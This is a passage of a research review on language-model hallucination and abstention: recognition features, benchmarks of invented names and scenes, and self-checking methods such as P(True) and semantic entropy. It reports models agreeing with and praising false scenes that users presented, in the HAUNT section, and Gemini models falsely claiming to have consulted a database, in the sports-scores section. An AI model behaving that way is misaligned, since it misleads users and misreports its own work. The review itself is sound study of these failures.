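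A share of 1 would mean the feature's value was enough to reproduce the whole difference. The share was small for both features, and abstention increased substantially only when the unknown-name feature exceeded its natural range. The method could detect effects at natural strengths, since it did so for a separate direction linked to refusing instructions.

Che and Li's result doesn't challenge the finding that the features track recognition, but it weakens the claim that these particular features control abstention. Abstention may depend on several signals that carry similar information. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between detection and control in Gemma 2 2B. The model's internal activity separated real names from invented ones perfectly, but pushing that activity along one direction that separated them made the model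 decline less often.

### Attempting or abstaining by default

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) argues that Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, has the opposite default. The model answered 235 of 784 questions correctly and 402 wrongly, and declined 147. All 147 refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, nearly all of which mention a year. On the 296 questions about earlier facts, it gave 156 wrong answers and never declined.

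The features fit this account. One was active in every refusal and promoted the word "As", the usual start of a sentence about the model's knowledge cutoff. None of the 32,768 features in the dictionary marked wrong answers in a comparable way. Kazei concludes that this model attempts an answer by default and refuses only when cued. The lack of a feature for wrong answers is weaker evidence than the pattern of refusals, because another dictionary might contain one.

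Kazei also pushed the model's representation towards refusal on questions it had answered wrongly. A strong push made almost every reply start like a refusal, but only about 30% ended up declining, and the rest went on to give an answer. Pushing in the other direction on questions the model had refused turned most of the refusals into wrong answers, so the model hadn't been withholding many correct ones.

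On the same questions, Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the post-cutoff ones it failed to answer correctly. Qwen declined only about a third, and Gemma 2 2B fell in between. All three had an overall accuracy between 30% and 32%, so differences in knowledge can't easily explain the gap. Kazei attributes it to post-training. Llama 3's developers taught it to decline questions it had confidently answered wrongly, while Qwen's published report describes no equivalent step. Testing this explanation properly would require training the same model with and without that step.

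Larger models also differ in whether they use familiarity to decide when to decline. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested 12 models on 1,200 real Polish people and places and 240 invented ones. Internal activity separated real from invented names in all four model families, but only Gemma-4-12B declined to answer without intervention. On an earlier set of names, steering along a familiarity direction could raise Gemma's refusals on well-known names from 24% to 100%, or cut its refusals on unknown names from 73% to zero. Qwen3-14B answered confidently throughout, but was right only 16% of the time even on the most-viewed tenth of the real names. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) likewise found that some models often declined when asked about people, while others always wrote a confident biography.

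Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined how the choice develops inside ten models from five families, including Qwen, Gemma and Llama. They compared two scores just before the first word of the reply:

margin = score of the best token for answering − score of the best token for abstaining

A positive margin means that the model gives the answering token a higher probability than the abstaining one. In one example from a Qwen model, the margin on an unanswerable question was 3.25, which made the answering token about 26 times as probable. Across the ten models, the margin was positive for an average of 27% of unanswerable questions. Components that promote answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstention acted later and were often too weak to reverse the choice.

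This seems to support Kazei's account, even in model families where other researchers found abstention to be the default. But the order of layers doesn't settle the dispute, because a late-layer component could still be active for every question unless a familiar name suppressed it. Moreover, Nguyen and colleagues used questions with no definite answer and passages that lacked the necessary evidence, not questions about unknown names.

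Together, the results suggest that recognising a name and abstaining are separable, and that models differ in how they connect the two. They suggest the following outcomes when a user asks for a boss's name.

| Subject of the question | Model that abstains by default | Model that attempts by default |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar game | Probably abstains | Probably invents a boss |
| Familiar game, recalled boss | Names the boss | Names the boss |
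| Familiar game, forgotten boss | May invent a boss | Probably invents a boss |

Scoring that rewards guessing gives developers a reason to prefer the behaviour in the last column. Neither default reliably prevents a false name when the model recognises the game but cannot recall the boss's name.

### Questions about things that don't exist

A user can also supply a false name. "Where is Drowned Warden found?" is a presupposing question, which takes the thing's existence for granted. Because the doubtful name is in the prompt, a recognition signal can respond to it before the model answers.

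*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested models on 62,411 nonexistent concepts, of which 36,901 were technical terms and 25,510 were names of events, creative works and places. A program built them from real parts. To make a term, it replaced half the words in a real one, sometimes with a blend of two words. For example, it turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry" by blending "enteric" and "macromolecule". It made most names by joining a common phrase to a rarer one from the same category, such as "Battle for" and "Wagner".

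The program then searched for each result in Dolma, a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens from web pages, books, code and academic papers. It tried four capitalization patterns and kept only concepts with no exact match. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged the replies, and Jung and Gonen counted any reply that didn't abstain as a failure.

The six core models, which are open and have 7 to 12 billion parameters, failed on 16.2% of questions that asked whether a concept existed and 33.4% of questions that asked what it meant. Their overall failure rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. The table shows results for a smaller set of invented names, which Jung and Gonen also tested on other models.

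| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4% | 7.9% | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.0% | 15.9% | 11.8% | 18.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 86.0% | 77.3% | 85.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.7% | 61.5% | 56.2% | 80.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 28.6% | 33.3% | 36.2% |

GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, had the widest gap. It rarely said that an invented name was real when asked directly, but usually gave a place when asked where it was. The effect of presupposition varies by model. The type of question made little difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Llama 3.1 8B failed less often on dates and places than on existence. With invented terms, models struggled more when asked about a term's uses or the origin of its name than about a date or place. Jung and Gonen suggest that such questions leave more room for plausible answers.

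Larger models weren't always safer. When asked where an invented thing was, Qwen 3 failed 33.3% of the time at 1.7 billion parameters, 16.1% at 14 billion and 43.1% at 32 billion.

The smallest Qwen model's results complicate Kazei's account of its default. The model abstained on at least two-thirds of every type of question in this test, so recent events can't be the only cue that makes it decline. One of Kazei's questions about earlier facts asked who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony, a missing detail about a familiar subject. The model's failure to decline such questions may partly reflect that familiarity, as with the famous game. This comparison is only suggestive because the two studies define abstention differently.

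### What a refusal can tell the user

Jung and Gonen compared the nonexistent concepts with real ones that appeared no more than 15 times in Dolma. They calculated abstention rates for 64 combinations of model, question type and data set. The rates for nonexistent concepts correlated at 0.755 with those for rare concepts and at 0.322 with those for common ones. Invented concepts are therefore a useful stand-in for rare ones, which are harder to collect in large numbers.

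Because of this likeness, a model may decline to describe both the invented "Drowned Warden" and the real but obscure "Drowned Cantor", so its refusal doesn't show which one is false. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B were among the best at rejecting invented concepts, but they also tended to abstain more on common real ones.

Jung and Gonen manually checked 64 replies in which a model had abstained and found that 17.2% still contained false or invented information about related things.

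The corpus check doesn't prove that a concept doesn't exist, because Dolma may lack the page that mentions it and contains nothing from after 2023. Two human raters also found the invented names noticeably less specific than real ones, and some are awkward, such as "Conference on Technology Asia-Pacific Digital". A model may reject them more easily than a well-formed boss name. Jung and Gonen also note that web search often helps current chatbots abstain, which these results don't capture.

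### Scenes that never happened

In *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025) apply presupposing questions to fiction, using a test called HAUNT. They had five models write two true statements and two lies about each of 1,000 popular films and 1,000 popular novels. In a separate step, each model labelled the statements "true", "false" or "don't know". Finally, a simulated user described the model's own two lies about a work as favourite scenes.

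When asked plainly, the models judged their own statements well. Their accuracy, excluding "I don't know" replies, ranged from 91.7% to 98.9% for films and from 91.5% to 97.4% for novels. However, the statements included deliberate lies, which differ from errors a model makes while trying to answer correctly, so the scores don't show how well a model would catch a name it had fabricated.

Several models then accepted the same lies from the user. One of DeepSeek's lies was that Red, a prisoner in *The Shawshank Redemption*, tries to escape in a laundry truck. When the user called this a favourite scene, DeepSeek praised it and explained why it was moving.

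Dutta and colleagues also tested an invented scene that the models had not written themselves. After ordinary conversation about a film, the user asked about "the scene with the Hitler reference", then insisted that the reference was explicit. The researchers estimate that about 11.6% of the films do contain such a reference. The table gives the results for films.

| Model | Judged its own statements correctly | Accepted its own lies | Confirmed a Hitler reference |
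|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 93.4% | Very few | 9.2% |
| Grok 4 | 97.1% | 11.2% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5 | 98.9% | 13.3% | 67.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 58.7% | 55.7% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 91.7% | 64.6% | 77.3% |

GPT-5 resisted most of its own lies but confirmed a Hitler reference in about two-thirds of the films, possibly because many of the lies contradict the plot. A model that can recall Andy Dufresne's escape from Shawshank can reject a scene in which guards recapture him. A passing mention of Hitler wouldn't contradict anything in most films, so rejecting it requires knowing that the script never includes one. "Drowned Warden" is hard to reject for the same reason, because knowing about Ashen Warden doesn't rule out another boss. The two conversations also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't establish that this is the cause.

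HAUNT has no outside record to check the lies against. If a model calls a statement false and later agrees with it, it has contradicted itself, but the test can't show which reply was right. The researchers had scripts or subtitles for nearly all the films, so they could estimate how many mention Hitler.

### Weak corrections

Even when a model detects a false premise, its reply may not make the error clear. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on false statements from academic subjects in five languages. Some prompts asked directly whether a statement was true. In others, a student or professor mentioned the statement while asking for search terms or papers about it.

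When the users asked for sources, 65.3% of the replies pushed back in some way. Across all such replies, 29.4% mixed pushback with praise or agreement, compared with 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Mixed replies usually began with the praise or agreement. Models also pushed back less when the user attributed the statement to a textbook than to a friend.

These statements concern academic facts rather than whether a name exists, but a user who asks for a guide to defeating Drowned Warden makes a similar request. A reply might describe the fight as memorable, give general advice and only then mention that details about the boss are hard to find. In an experiment with 300 people, the researchers found that such ambiguous pushback may fail to correct a false belief.

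## What a model can learn by judging its own answer

After answering "Drowned Warden", a model could reread the name and judge whether the game has such a boss. This is a self-check, a test that uses only the model that produced the answer. It can catch the false name only if the model has stored information that counts against the name and uses that information better when judging a name than when producing one.

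### The information behind the verdict

The question includes the game's title but none of its bosses, and the model produced its answer from its weights. The instruction to check the answer and any randomness in sampling the verdict add no information about the game, so any information about its bosses in the verdict must also come from the weights.

Suppose the game had two possible versions, identical except that the second boss is called Drowned Cantor in one and Drowned Warden in the other. If this boss appears nowhere in the training data, the same training run produces the same weights for both versions, so the model is equally likely to accept "Drowned Warden" whichever version is real. Accepting the name is right for only one version, and so is rejecting it, so the model's average accuracy over the two is 50%. A stricter instruction, a second check or longer reasoning would affect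 the verdict equally for both versions, leaving the average at 50%.

The general form of this argument is the data-processing inequality from information theory:

I(T; V) ≤ I(T; W)

Here T is the truth about the bosses, W is the weights and V is the verdict. I(T; V) is how many bits of information the verdict carries about the truth. The inequality holds because the truth can influence the verdict only through the weights, and processing can lose information but can't create it.

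Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, ask how a model could improve by training on outputs it rates highly itself. They suggest that models contain "hidden knowledge", which is in the weights but hard to reach by generating text. Calculating the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the most probable whole answer can be computationally hard, so checking may bring out knowledge that generation missed.

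Suppose the model starts its answer with "Drowned" 40% of the time and "Ashen" 35% of the time. After "Drowned", it continues with "Cantor" and "Warden" equally often, so each full name has a probability of 20%. After "Ashen", it continues with "Warden" 90% of the time, so "Ashen Warden" has a probability of 31.5%. A model that picks the most likely token at each step starts with "Drowned" and may name a false boss. A check that compares the probabilities of whole names selects "Ashen Warden", which is real, and so improves the answer without any new information about the game.

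A check can also apply a pattern that the model didn't use when generating the answer. If the model has stored the boss name "Ashen Warden" and the fact that no two bosses' names share a word, it has reason to reject "Drowned Warden".

The limit doesn't apply when someone else supplies the name. If a player who has finished the game asks whether Drowned Cantor is a boss, the question contains information that may be missing from the weights. This matters for interpreting experiments, because many of them give the model a correct answer to recognise.

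### A checker with the same memory

In the nine-name example, the model retrieves a correct pairing with probability λ and otherwise joins a first word and a second word at random. Suppose a checker scores each name by how likely this process is to produce it:

score of a real name = λ/3 + (1 − λ)/9

score of a false name = (1 − λ)/9

At λ = 0, all nine names score 1/9, or 0.111, so no cut-off can separate the real names from the false ones. At λ = 0.5, each real name scores 0.222 and each false one 0.056. The generator gives a false name a third of the time, but a checker that rejected every name scoring below 0.1 would catch all the false ones.

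In theory, the scores separate real names from false ones whenever λ is above 0. But at λ = 0.05, a real name scores 0.122 and a false one 0.106, so a slight bias toward a common word such as "Warden" could reverse the order. The checker also needs a suitable cut-off, which it can't set from the scores without some information about how they relate to the truth.

A wrongly learned pairing does more damage. Suppose the model still retrieves a pairing half the time, but half of those retrievals produce "Drowned Warden", perhaps because fans repeated a mistake online, and the other half are split equally among the three real names.

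| Name | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.5, with the wrong pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each real boss | 0.111 | 0.222 | 0.139 |
| Drowned Warden | 0.111 | 0.056 | 0.306 |
| Each other false name | 0.111 | 0.056 | 0.056 |

The checker now ranks a false name first, because its score measures how strongly the model associates the words with the game. Choosing the highest-scoring name every time would raise the rate of false answers from 58% to 100%.

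### Recognising a fact before producing it

This example assumes that judging and producing a name use memory in the same way. A real network may do better when it judges, because the name in the prompt can act as a cue.

Calderon and colleagues found some evidence of this in questions that reverse the order in which a text presents a fact. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the original order, but 74% when it was reversed. When the researchers gave the models a list of possible answers, reversed questions were no harder for most of the 13 models, and nine did better on them. But each list contained the correct answer, which a model doesn't have when it checks a false name it produced.

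The strongest evidence that judging can outperform producing comes from Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*. They study the generation–verification gap, the difference between how well a model judges a proposed answer and how well it produces one. Their measure of generation is the average probability of giving the correct answer. For verification, they imagine a user who proposes a false answer with probability α:

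verification = (1 − α) × P(accept a true answer) + α × P(reject a false answer)

A model can score well on this by always giving the same verdict. If only 10% of proposals are false, accepting everything scores 0.9. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract the best score that such a strategy could achieve:

useful verification = verification − max(α, 1 − α)

To control what the models had seen, they invented 150 facts about subjects such as medicine and politics. One is that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote ten training sentences for each fact and used them to train eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. After each pass through the data, they asked each model to supply the answer, confirm it and reject a wrong one. None of these questions had appeared in training.

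All eight models learned to verify the facts before they could generate them. For a time, a model could judge answers well above chance while producing almost no correct ones itself. More training usually closed the gap, though a small Phi-4 model kept one throughout. The researchers also tested whether the models had just become more likely to answer yes to questions about Hoibalbali, by asking whether it cured real diseases such as malaria. Performance on these control questions stayed close to its original level.

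Verification also outlasted generation when Davidson and colleagues continued training on about 1,000 unrelated factual sentences. Generation collapsed, while verification declined more gradually and levelled off at a higher accuracy. A model might therefore become unable to name Drowned Cantor but still confirm the name when a user mentions it.

When the researchers instead replaced a fact by changing the answer in every training sentence, the models began to produce the new answer but still accepted the old one. Similarly, if a studio renamed a boss in an update, a model trained on pages from both periods could give the new name and still accept the old one. The new pages might not state that the old name was wrong.

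These experiments add facts to already trained models, using short sentences that state each fact directly. Real text about a game is messier, so we can't use the number of training passes in the study to estimate how many web pages a model needs before it recognises a boss.

### Sports scores and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues propose three regimes. With very little exposure, a model can neither verify nor generate a fact. With more exposure, it can verify the fact but not reliably generate it, and with enough, it can do both.

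The researchers looked for the same pattern in commercial models, using closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The index receives the most coverage and lottery numbers the least. To create false statements, the researchers changed index values by up to 2%, scores by 1 to 10 points, and two of the five main lottery numbers. The models generally did better on well-covered facts and recent events, and they never fully reached the third regime for lottery numbers.

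When asked for the scores of NBA games from 2013, GPT-5.4 with low reasoning effort was correct 50% of the time. When judging scores it was given, it accepted 80% of true ones and rejected 88% of false ones. In the researchers' illustration, Alice and Bob disagree about a score and Alice is right. If the model's verdicts on the two scores are independent, multiplying these rates gives a 70% chance that it accepts only Alice's score, 2.4% that it accepts only Bob's, about 10% that it accepts both, and 17.6% that it accepts neither.

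The model is much better at settling such a dispute than at answering unaided. But the percentages for generation and verification aren't directly comparable, because random guessing gets half of yes-or-no verdicts right and almost no basketball scores. With equal numbers of true and false proposals, GPT-5.4's verification score is 0.84, or 0.34 after the correction. If only 10% of proposals were false, its score would be 0.81, below the 0.90 it would get by accepting everything.

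The correction also changes how a weak model compares with a stronger one. GPT-5.4 Nano produced almost no correct answers across the three sets of facts, and its verification accuracy averaged 39%. Subtracting generation accuracy from verification accuracy gives it a gap of 39 points, compared with 28 for the full GPT-5.4, even though Nano's verdicts were less accurate than coin tosses. Nano declined to answer many questions, but no model declined a request to verify an answer.

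The models' replies sometimes made a check look better informed than it was. Gemini models often wrote that they had checked a database, although Davidson and colleagues believe the models had no web search. In one reply about a 2002 lottery draw, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that statements in such prompts often match the data they came from, and accepted the numbers. This reasoning relied on a guess about how someone wrote the prompt, without any memory of the draw.

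Raising the reasoning effort from low to medium didn't close the gap. It left generation almost unchanged in every model. Its effect on verdicts varied, as these averages over the three sets of facts show.

| Model | True statements accepted, low → medium effort | False statements rejected, low → medium effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 82% → 90% | 64% → 61% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 71% → 91% | 54% → 43% |
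| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% → 86% | 83% → 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 78% → 63% | 56% → 63% |

With more effort, GPT-5.4 Mini accepted more true statements but also more false ones. A user who saw only how often it confirmed true names would think the check had improved, even though it caught fewer fabrications.

This result is compatible with the large benefit of reasoning that Calderon and colleagues measured. They compared reasoning with no reasoning, whereas Davidson and colleagues compared two levels of reasoning. A model may recall most of what it can during its initial reasoning, so that further reasoning adds little.

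A second model's mistakes aren't necessarily independent of the first's either. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false statement in 17.2% of the NBA cases, about 2.3 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. The rate was 40.2% for lottery numbers, 1.4 times the expected rate, and 3.0% for share prices, 3.3 times the expected rate. This doesn't prove that the models learned the same false information, because some facts may be obscure to both. But agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

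### Filtering a model's own answers

The benefit disappeared when Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, had models judge their own answers to factual questions. They sampled 128 answers to each question, asked the same model to rate every answer, and kept those it rated highly. They define the generation–verification gap by how much this helps:

gap = accuracy of the answers kept − accuracy of all the answers

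They tested this on 3,610 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Qwen-2 base models answered between 6.5% and 41.5% of them correctly, depending on model size. Filtering changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point, and sometimes reduced it. Some Qwen-1.5 and Llama 2 models lost one or two points.

The same kind of check was more useful in mathematics, where it raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model on school-level problems by 4.7 points. Song and colleagues suggest that producing a fact depends only on whether the model has learned it, so checking the answer adds little.

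As another explanation, Davidson and colleagues propose that Natural Questions may mostly cover facts the models had seen often enough to generate as reliably as they could verify them. This could account for the questions the models answered correctly, but their overall accuracy was low, and a model that is right 6.5% of the time has clearly not reached that stage on most of the questions. The dataset could still mainly cover facts the models had learned either well or not at all, with few in between.

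The difference in method explains more. In the NBA test, GPT-5.4 could approve a correct score that it would never have produced. In the Natural Questions test, the correct answer had to be among the 128 samples. If all of a model's samples named Drowned Warden, no filter could replace them with Drowned Cantor. Filtering also couldn't help if all the samples were correct. The accuracy gain therefore comes from questions with both right and wrong samples, and it doesn't measure how well a self-check would decide when to abstain.

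In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, and drew 1,000 answers to each question. In 56% of cases, none of the answers was correct.

The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time. Choosing the sampled answer that the model was most likely to generate raised this to 22.3%. Choosing with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict correctness from the model's internal activity, raised it to 23.7%. When the researchers added the correct answer to the candidates wherever it was missing, the same probe reached 32.0%. The models' internal activity therefore held enough information to identify some correct answers that the models had failed to produce in 1,000 attempts. An ordinary self-check would have missed these answers because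 it only judges what the model has produced.

Better judgement would also help. A perfect judge choosing among the original samples would have been right 44.3% of the time, almost twice as often as the probe. So in many cases the model produced the correct answer at least once but couldn't pick it out. The researchers suggest some of these answers were lucky guesses.

For every model and type of question, asking the model whether each candidate answer was true ranked the candidates better than its probability of generating them did. This self-check could still fail badly on a tempting error. When asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose model number is also the name of a BMW engine, Gemma 2 9B answered "BMW" with a probability of 76%. When asked to judge the answers, it gave both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" a 98% chance of being true. It easily rejected Stellantis, a carmaker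 with no such connection to the number.

### Why a model's own errors are harder to reject

The Volvo example suggests why a model's high rejection rate for false answers supplied by a researcher can be misleading. If the researcher creates those answers at random, the model will barely associate many of them with the question. The errors that the model produces itself tend to be more strongly associated with the question.

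We can measure this difference in the nine-name example. Suppose the checker accepts every name with a score above 0.1. It then accepts all three real bosses and the false name "Drowned Warden", and rejects the other five false names. If a tester supplied the six false names equally often, the checker would reject 83% of them. But "Drowned Warden" makes up 52% of the model's own false answers, so the checker would reject only 48% of those. The same weakness lets a model classify random names well while often fabricating one in particular.

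Davidson and colleagues found a similar effect with the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly American song chart. They asked models to judge false claims about which song held a given position in a given week. Some claims used a random song from the top ten. Others used a song that had held that position up to five weeks earlier or later, so the model could have learned a real connection between the song and the position.

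The models rejected these neighbouring-week songs less often than random ones. The difference was largest for songs one week away and shrank towards five weeks. In a statistical model that accounted for the year and the distance in weeks, the odds of rejection were about 42% lower for GPT-5.4 and 37% lower for Gemini 3 Flash. If GPT-5.4 rejected 80% of random songs, for example, a 42% reduction in the odds would lower its rejection rate to about 70%.

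"Drowned Warden" resembles a song from the wrong week, because both of its words come from the names of real bosses in the game. The chart test is only indirect evidence, though, because Davidson and colleagues chose the songs themselves and did not test a model on false answers it had generated. A model might find its own mistakes easier to reject than these songs, or much harder.

The missing number, how often the model rejects its own wrong answers, could decide whether a self-check is worthwhile. For the 2013 NBA games, half of GPT-5.4's own answers were wrong, and it accepted 80% of true scores. If it also rejected 88% of its own wrong scores, its verdicts would be right 84% of the time. If it rejected only 20% of them, it would accept true and false answers equally often, and its verdicts would not help tell them apart.

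Song and colleagues found that a more capable model's errors were harder for a given checker to detect. So even if a better model makes fewer mistakes, those mistakes won't necessarily be easier to catch.

### What a check does to 100 names

Suppose a model lists 100 characters from several games, 70 real and 30 false. A self-check that accepts 90% of the real names and 70% of the false ones leaves 63 real names and 21 false ones, so 25% of the accepted names are still false. The check has removed nine false names but also seven real ones.

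Now suppose a program compares the names with a character list from the games' files. It accepts 95% of the real names, missing a few because of alternative spellings. It also accepts 2% of the false ones, perhaps because they match the name of an item. On average this leaves 66.5 real names and 0.6 false ones, so about 1% of the accepted names are false.

| Check | Real names accepted | False names accepted | Share of accepted names that are false |
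|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 | 30% |
| Self-check | 63 | 21 | 25% |
| Verdicts as accurate as GPT-5.4's on 2013 NBA games | 56 | 3.6 | 6% |
| Character list | 66.5 | 0.6 | 0.9% |

The rates for the self-check and the list are invented for illustration. The most important measure is how much more often a check accepts real names than false ones. The self-check is only about 1.3 times as likely to accept a real name as a false one, while the list is nearly 48 times as likely. The NBA row shows that a model's judgement could remove most of the false names, but those rates came from errors that the researchers supplied.

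Repeating the self-check might not help much. Even if a second verdict were independent of the first, accepting only names that passed twice would reduce the false share from 25% to about 21%. If both verdicts came from the same mistaken memory, false names that passed once would usually pass again.

A stricter check catches more wrong answers but also flags more correct ones. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found this tradeoff when comparing voting rules for combining a model's several verdicts on an answer. When the models then revised the flagged answers, they spoiled correct answers more often than they fixed wrong ones. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar failures when models correct themselves without outside feedback, but adds that further training can improve the skill.

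The same self-check would perform worse on a more obscure set of games. If 70 of the 100 names were false, it would accept 27 real names and 49 false ones, so 64% of the accepted names would be false. Checking the names against the character list instead would reduce that share to about 5%.

These calculations depend on acceptance rates that a model can't establish by examining itself. *The Verification Tax* (2026) proves a related limit on measuring calibration error, the mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model and a badly calibrated one can produce identical answers, confidence scores and self-assessments. In the worst case, an estimate of calibration error based only on these outputs is wrong by at least 0.5 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The same difficulty arises with acceptance rates, although the theorem doesn't cover whether an individual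 name is real. Someone has to compare a sample of a self-check's verdicts with an outside record to discover that it accepts, say, 70% of the false names.

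## Self-checking methods and what they catch

Without the game's files, a model can check "Drowned Warden" by judging the name directly, by answering the original question again several times, or by answering new questions about the boss. Researchers introduced the best-known versions of these checks between 2022 and 2024 using models that are now old, so the exact scores matter less today than the kinds of error each check missed.

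### Asking whether the answer is true

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters answer questions and then judge their own answers. The second prompt repeated the question, presented the model's answer as a "proposed answer" and asked whether it was true or false. The score, called P(True), is the probability that the model assigns to "true".

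Answers that the largest model gave a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general. However, this result averages across trivia, story completion, arithmetic, school mathematics and programming, and only trivia closely resembles recalling a boss's name.

The models were worse at judging their own answers than answers written by people, and tended to rate their own as more plausible. With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed close to 50% for typical answers. Adding 20 examples mainly brought the scores closer to how often the answers were correct, and did less to separate right answers from wrong ones.

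On short-answer questions, a model was considerably better at judging one of its own sampled answers after seeing five of them. A list containing "Drowned Warden", "Drowned Cantor" and "Drowned King" would suggest weak recall, but a list with "Drowned Warden" five times would give the model no reason for doubt.

Reasoning before giving a verdict can also help a model catch errors. Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, had models paraphrase true sentences and then change one fact in each to make a plausible false version. In one example, the musician Paul Mounsey's nationality was changed from Scottish to Irish. GPT-3.5 Turbo caught 21.9% of its own false sentences when it gave an immediate verdict and 58.2% when it reasoned step by step. With step-by-step reasoning, it also wrongly flagged more true sentences, about 11% compared with 4%.

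With reasoning, GPT-3.5 Turbo caught more than 80% of the false sentences about geography and companies, but under 40% of those about people and entertainment. It also did better on subjects with more Wikipedia page views. A little-known game would therefore be a hard case, because it falls under entertainment and would have few page views.

The models wrote these false sentences on request, so the sentences may differ from natural errors. To check, Kadotani and colleagues blanked out the changed fact and had the model fill the gap. Its answer matched the false one 3.17% of the time, against 0.775% expected by chance. They treat this as evidence that the sentences reproduce real hallucinations, but the model still rarely gave those false answers by itself. The test is therefore weak evidence about how often a model would reject a boss's name it had just made up.

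*A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (Yang, Sun and Wan, 2023) examines errors that ChatGPT made without being told to. ChatGPT wrote 300 short encyclopedia articles, and human annotators found false or unverifiable statements in 78 of them. When asked whether each article was factual, ChatGPT judged all 300 to be factual.

A yes-or-no verdict can leave out useful information. If a model gives every real boss a 95% probability of being real and every false one 70%, it would answer "yes" to all of them, yet a cut-off at 80% would separate them perfectly. Researchers therefore often report AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random false answer as more suspect than a random true one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. This model would score 1, even though its yes-or-no verdicts catch none of the false bosses.

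Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested P(True) on models' own answers. They used open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and gave them worked examples and several sampled answers to compare. The AUROC averaged 0.698, meaning that P(True) was higher for a true answer than for a false one about 70% of the time.

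Asking a model whether it knows an answer can give a different result from asking for the answer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) gives an example in which a model correctly named lignite as a brown, fibrous coal, but said it didn't know when "Do you know the answer?" came before the question. In another example, a model said it didn't know when asked directly, but gave a detailed wrong answer to the "do you know" version. After further training, the model was consistent in both cases. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the two responses disagree.

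### Comparing several answers

Sampling methods check whether a model's answers vary when the same question is repeated, instead of asking the model to judge its answer. If weak recall leaves several names with similar probabilities, repeating the question should produce more than one of them.

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, had GPT-3 write 238 encyclopedia-style passages and then 20 more versions of each. In one variant of their method, a language model takes a sentence from the original passage and decides whether each new version supports it. Support counts as 0 and lack of support as 1, and the sentence's score is the average over N versions:

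score = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N

SelfCheckGPT gives the sentence "The second boss is Drowned Warden" a score of 0.75 if 15 of the 20 new versions fail to support it. Annotators judged 73% of the 1,908 original sentences at least partly wrong, and SelfCheckGPT detected these better than methods based on GPT-3's token probabilities. The researchers avoided very obscure subjects by choosing ones with long Wikipedia articles, so the test doesn't cover anything like a forgotten game.

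Farquhar and colleagues group the samples by meaning, so that different wordings of the same answer don't count as disagreement. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a language model decides. They then calculate semantic entropy:

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) × ln P(c | x)

Here P(c | x) is the probability that the model's answer to question x has meaning c, and the sum runs over all meanings. Users who can't see the model's probabilities can estimate P(c | x) as the share of sampled answers with meaning c.

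Suppose someone asks which boss guards the game's sunken chapel, and the correct answer is Drowned Cantor. The table shows three possible sets of ten samples.

| Samples | Correct | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Drowned Cantor ×10 | 10 | 0 |
| Drowned Warden ×4, Drowned Cantor ×3, Drowned King ×2, Pale Cantor ×1 | 3 | 1.28 |
| Drowned Warden ×10 | 0 | 0 |

The high entropy in the second row is a good reason to abstain, but the method can't tell the first row from the third.

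The question also needs to have only one right answer. "Name a boss from this game" has three, so a model that knows them all might answer "Ashen Warden" four times and "Drowned Cantor" and "Pale Huntress" three times each. All ten answers would be correct, but their semantic entropy would be 1.09, which would make the model look nearly as unreliable as the one in the second row.

With ten samples per question, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for an entropy measure that ignored shared meanings. The averages cover five data sets, including one of school mathematics problems. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so its disadvantage may be smaller in stronger models.

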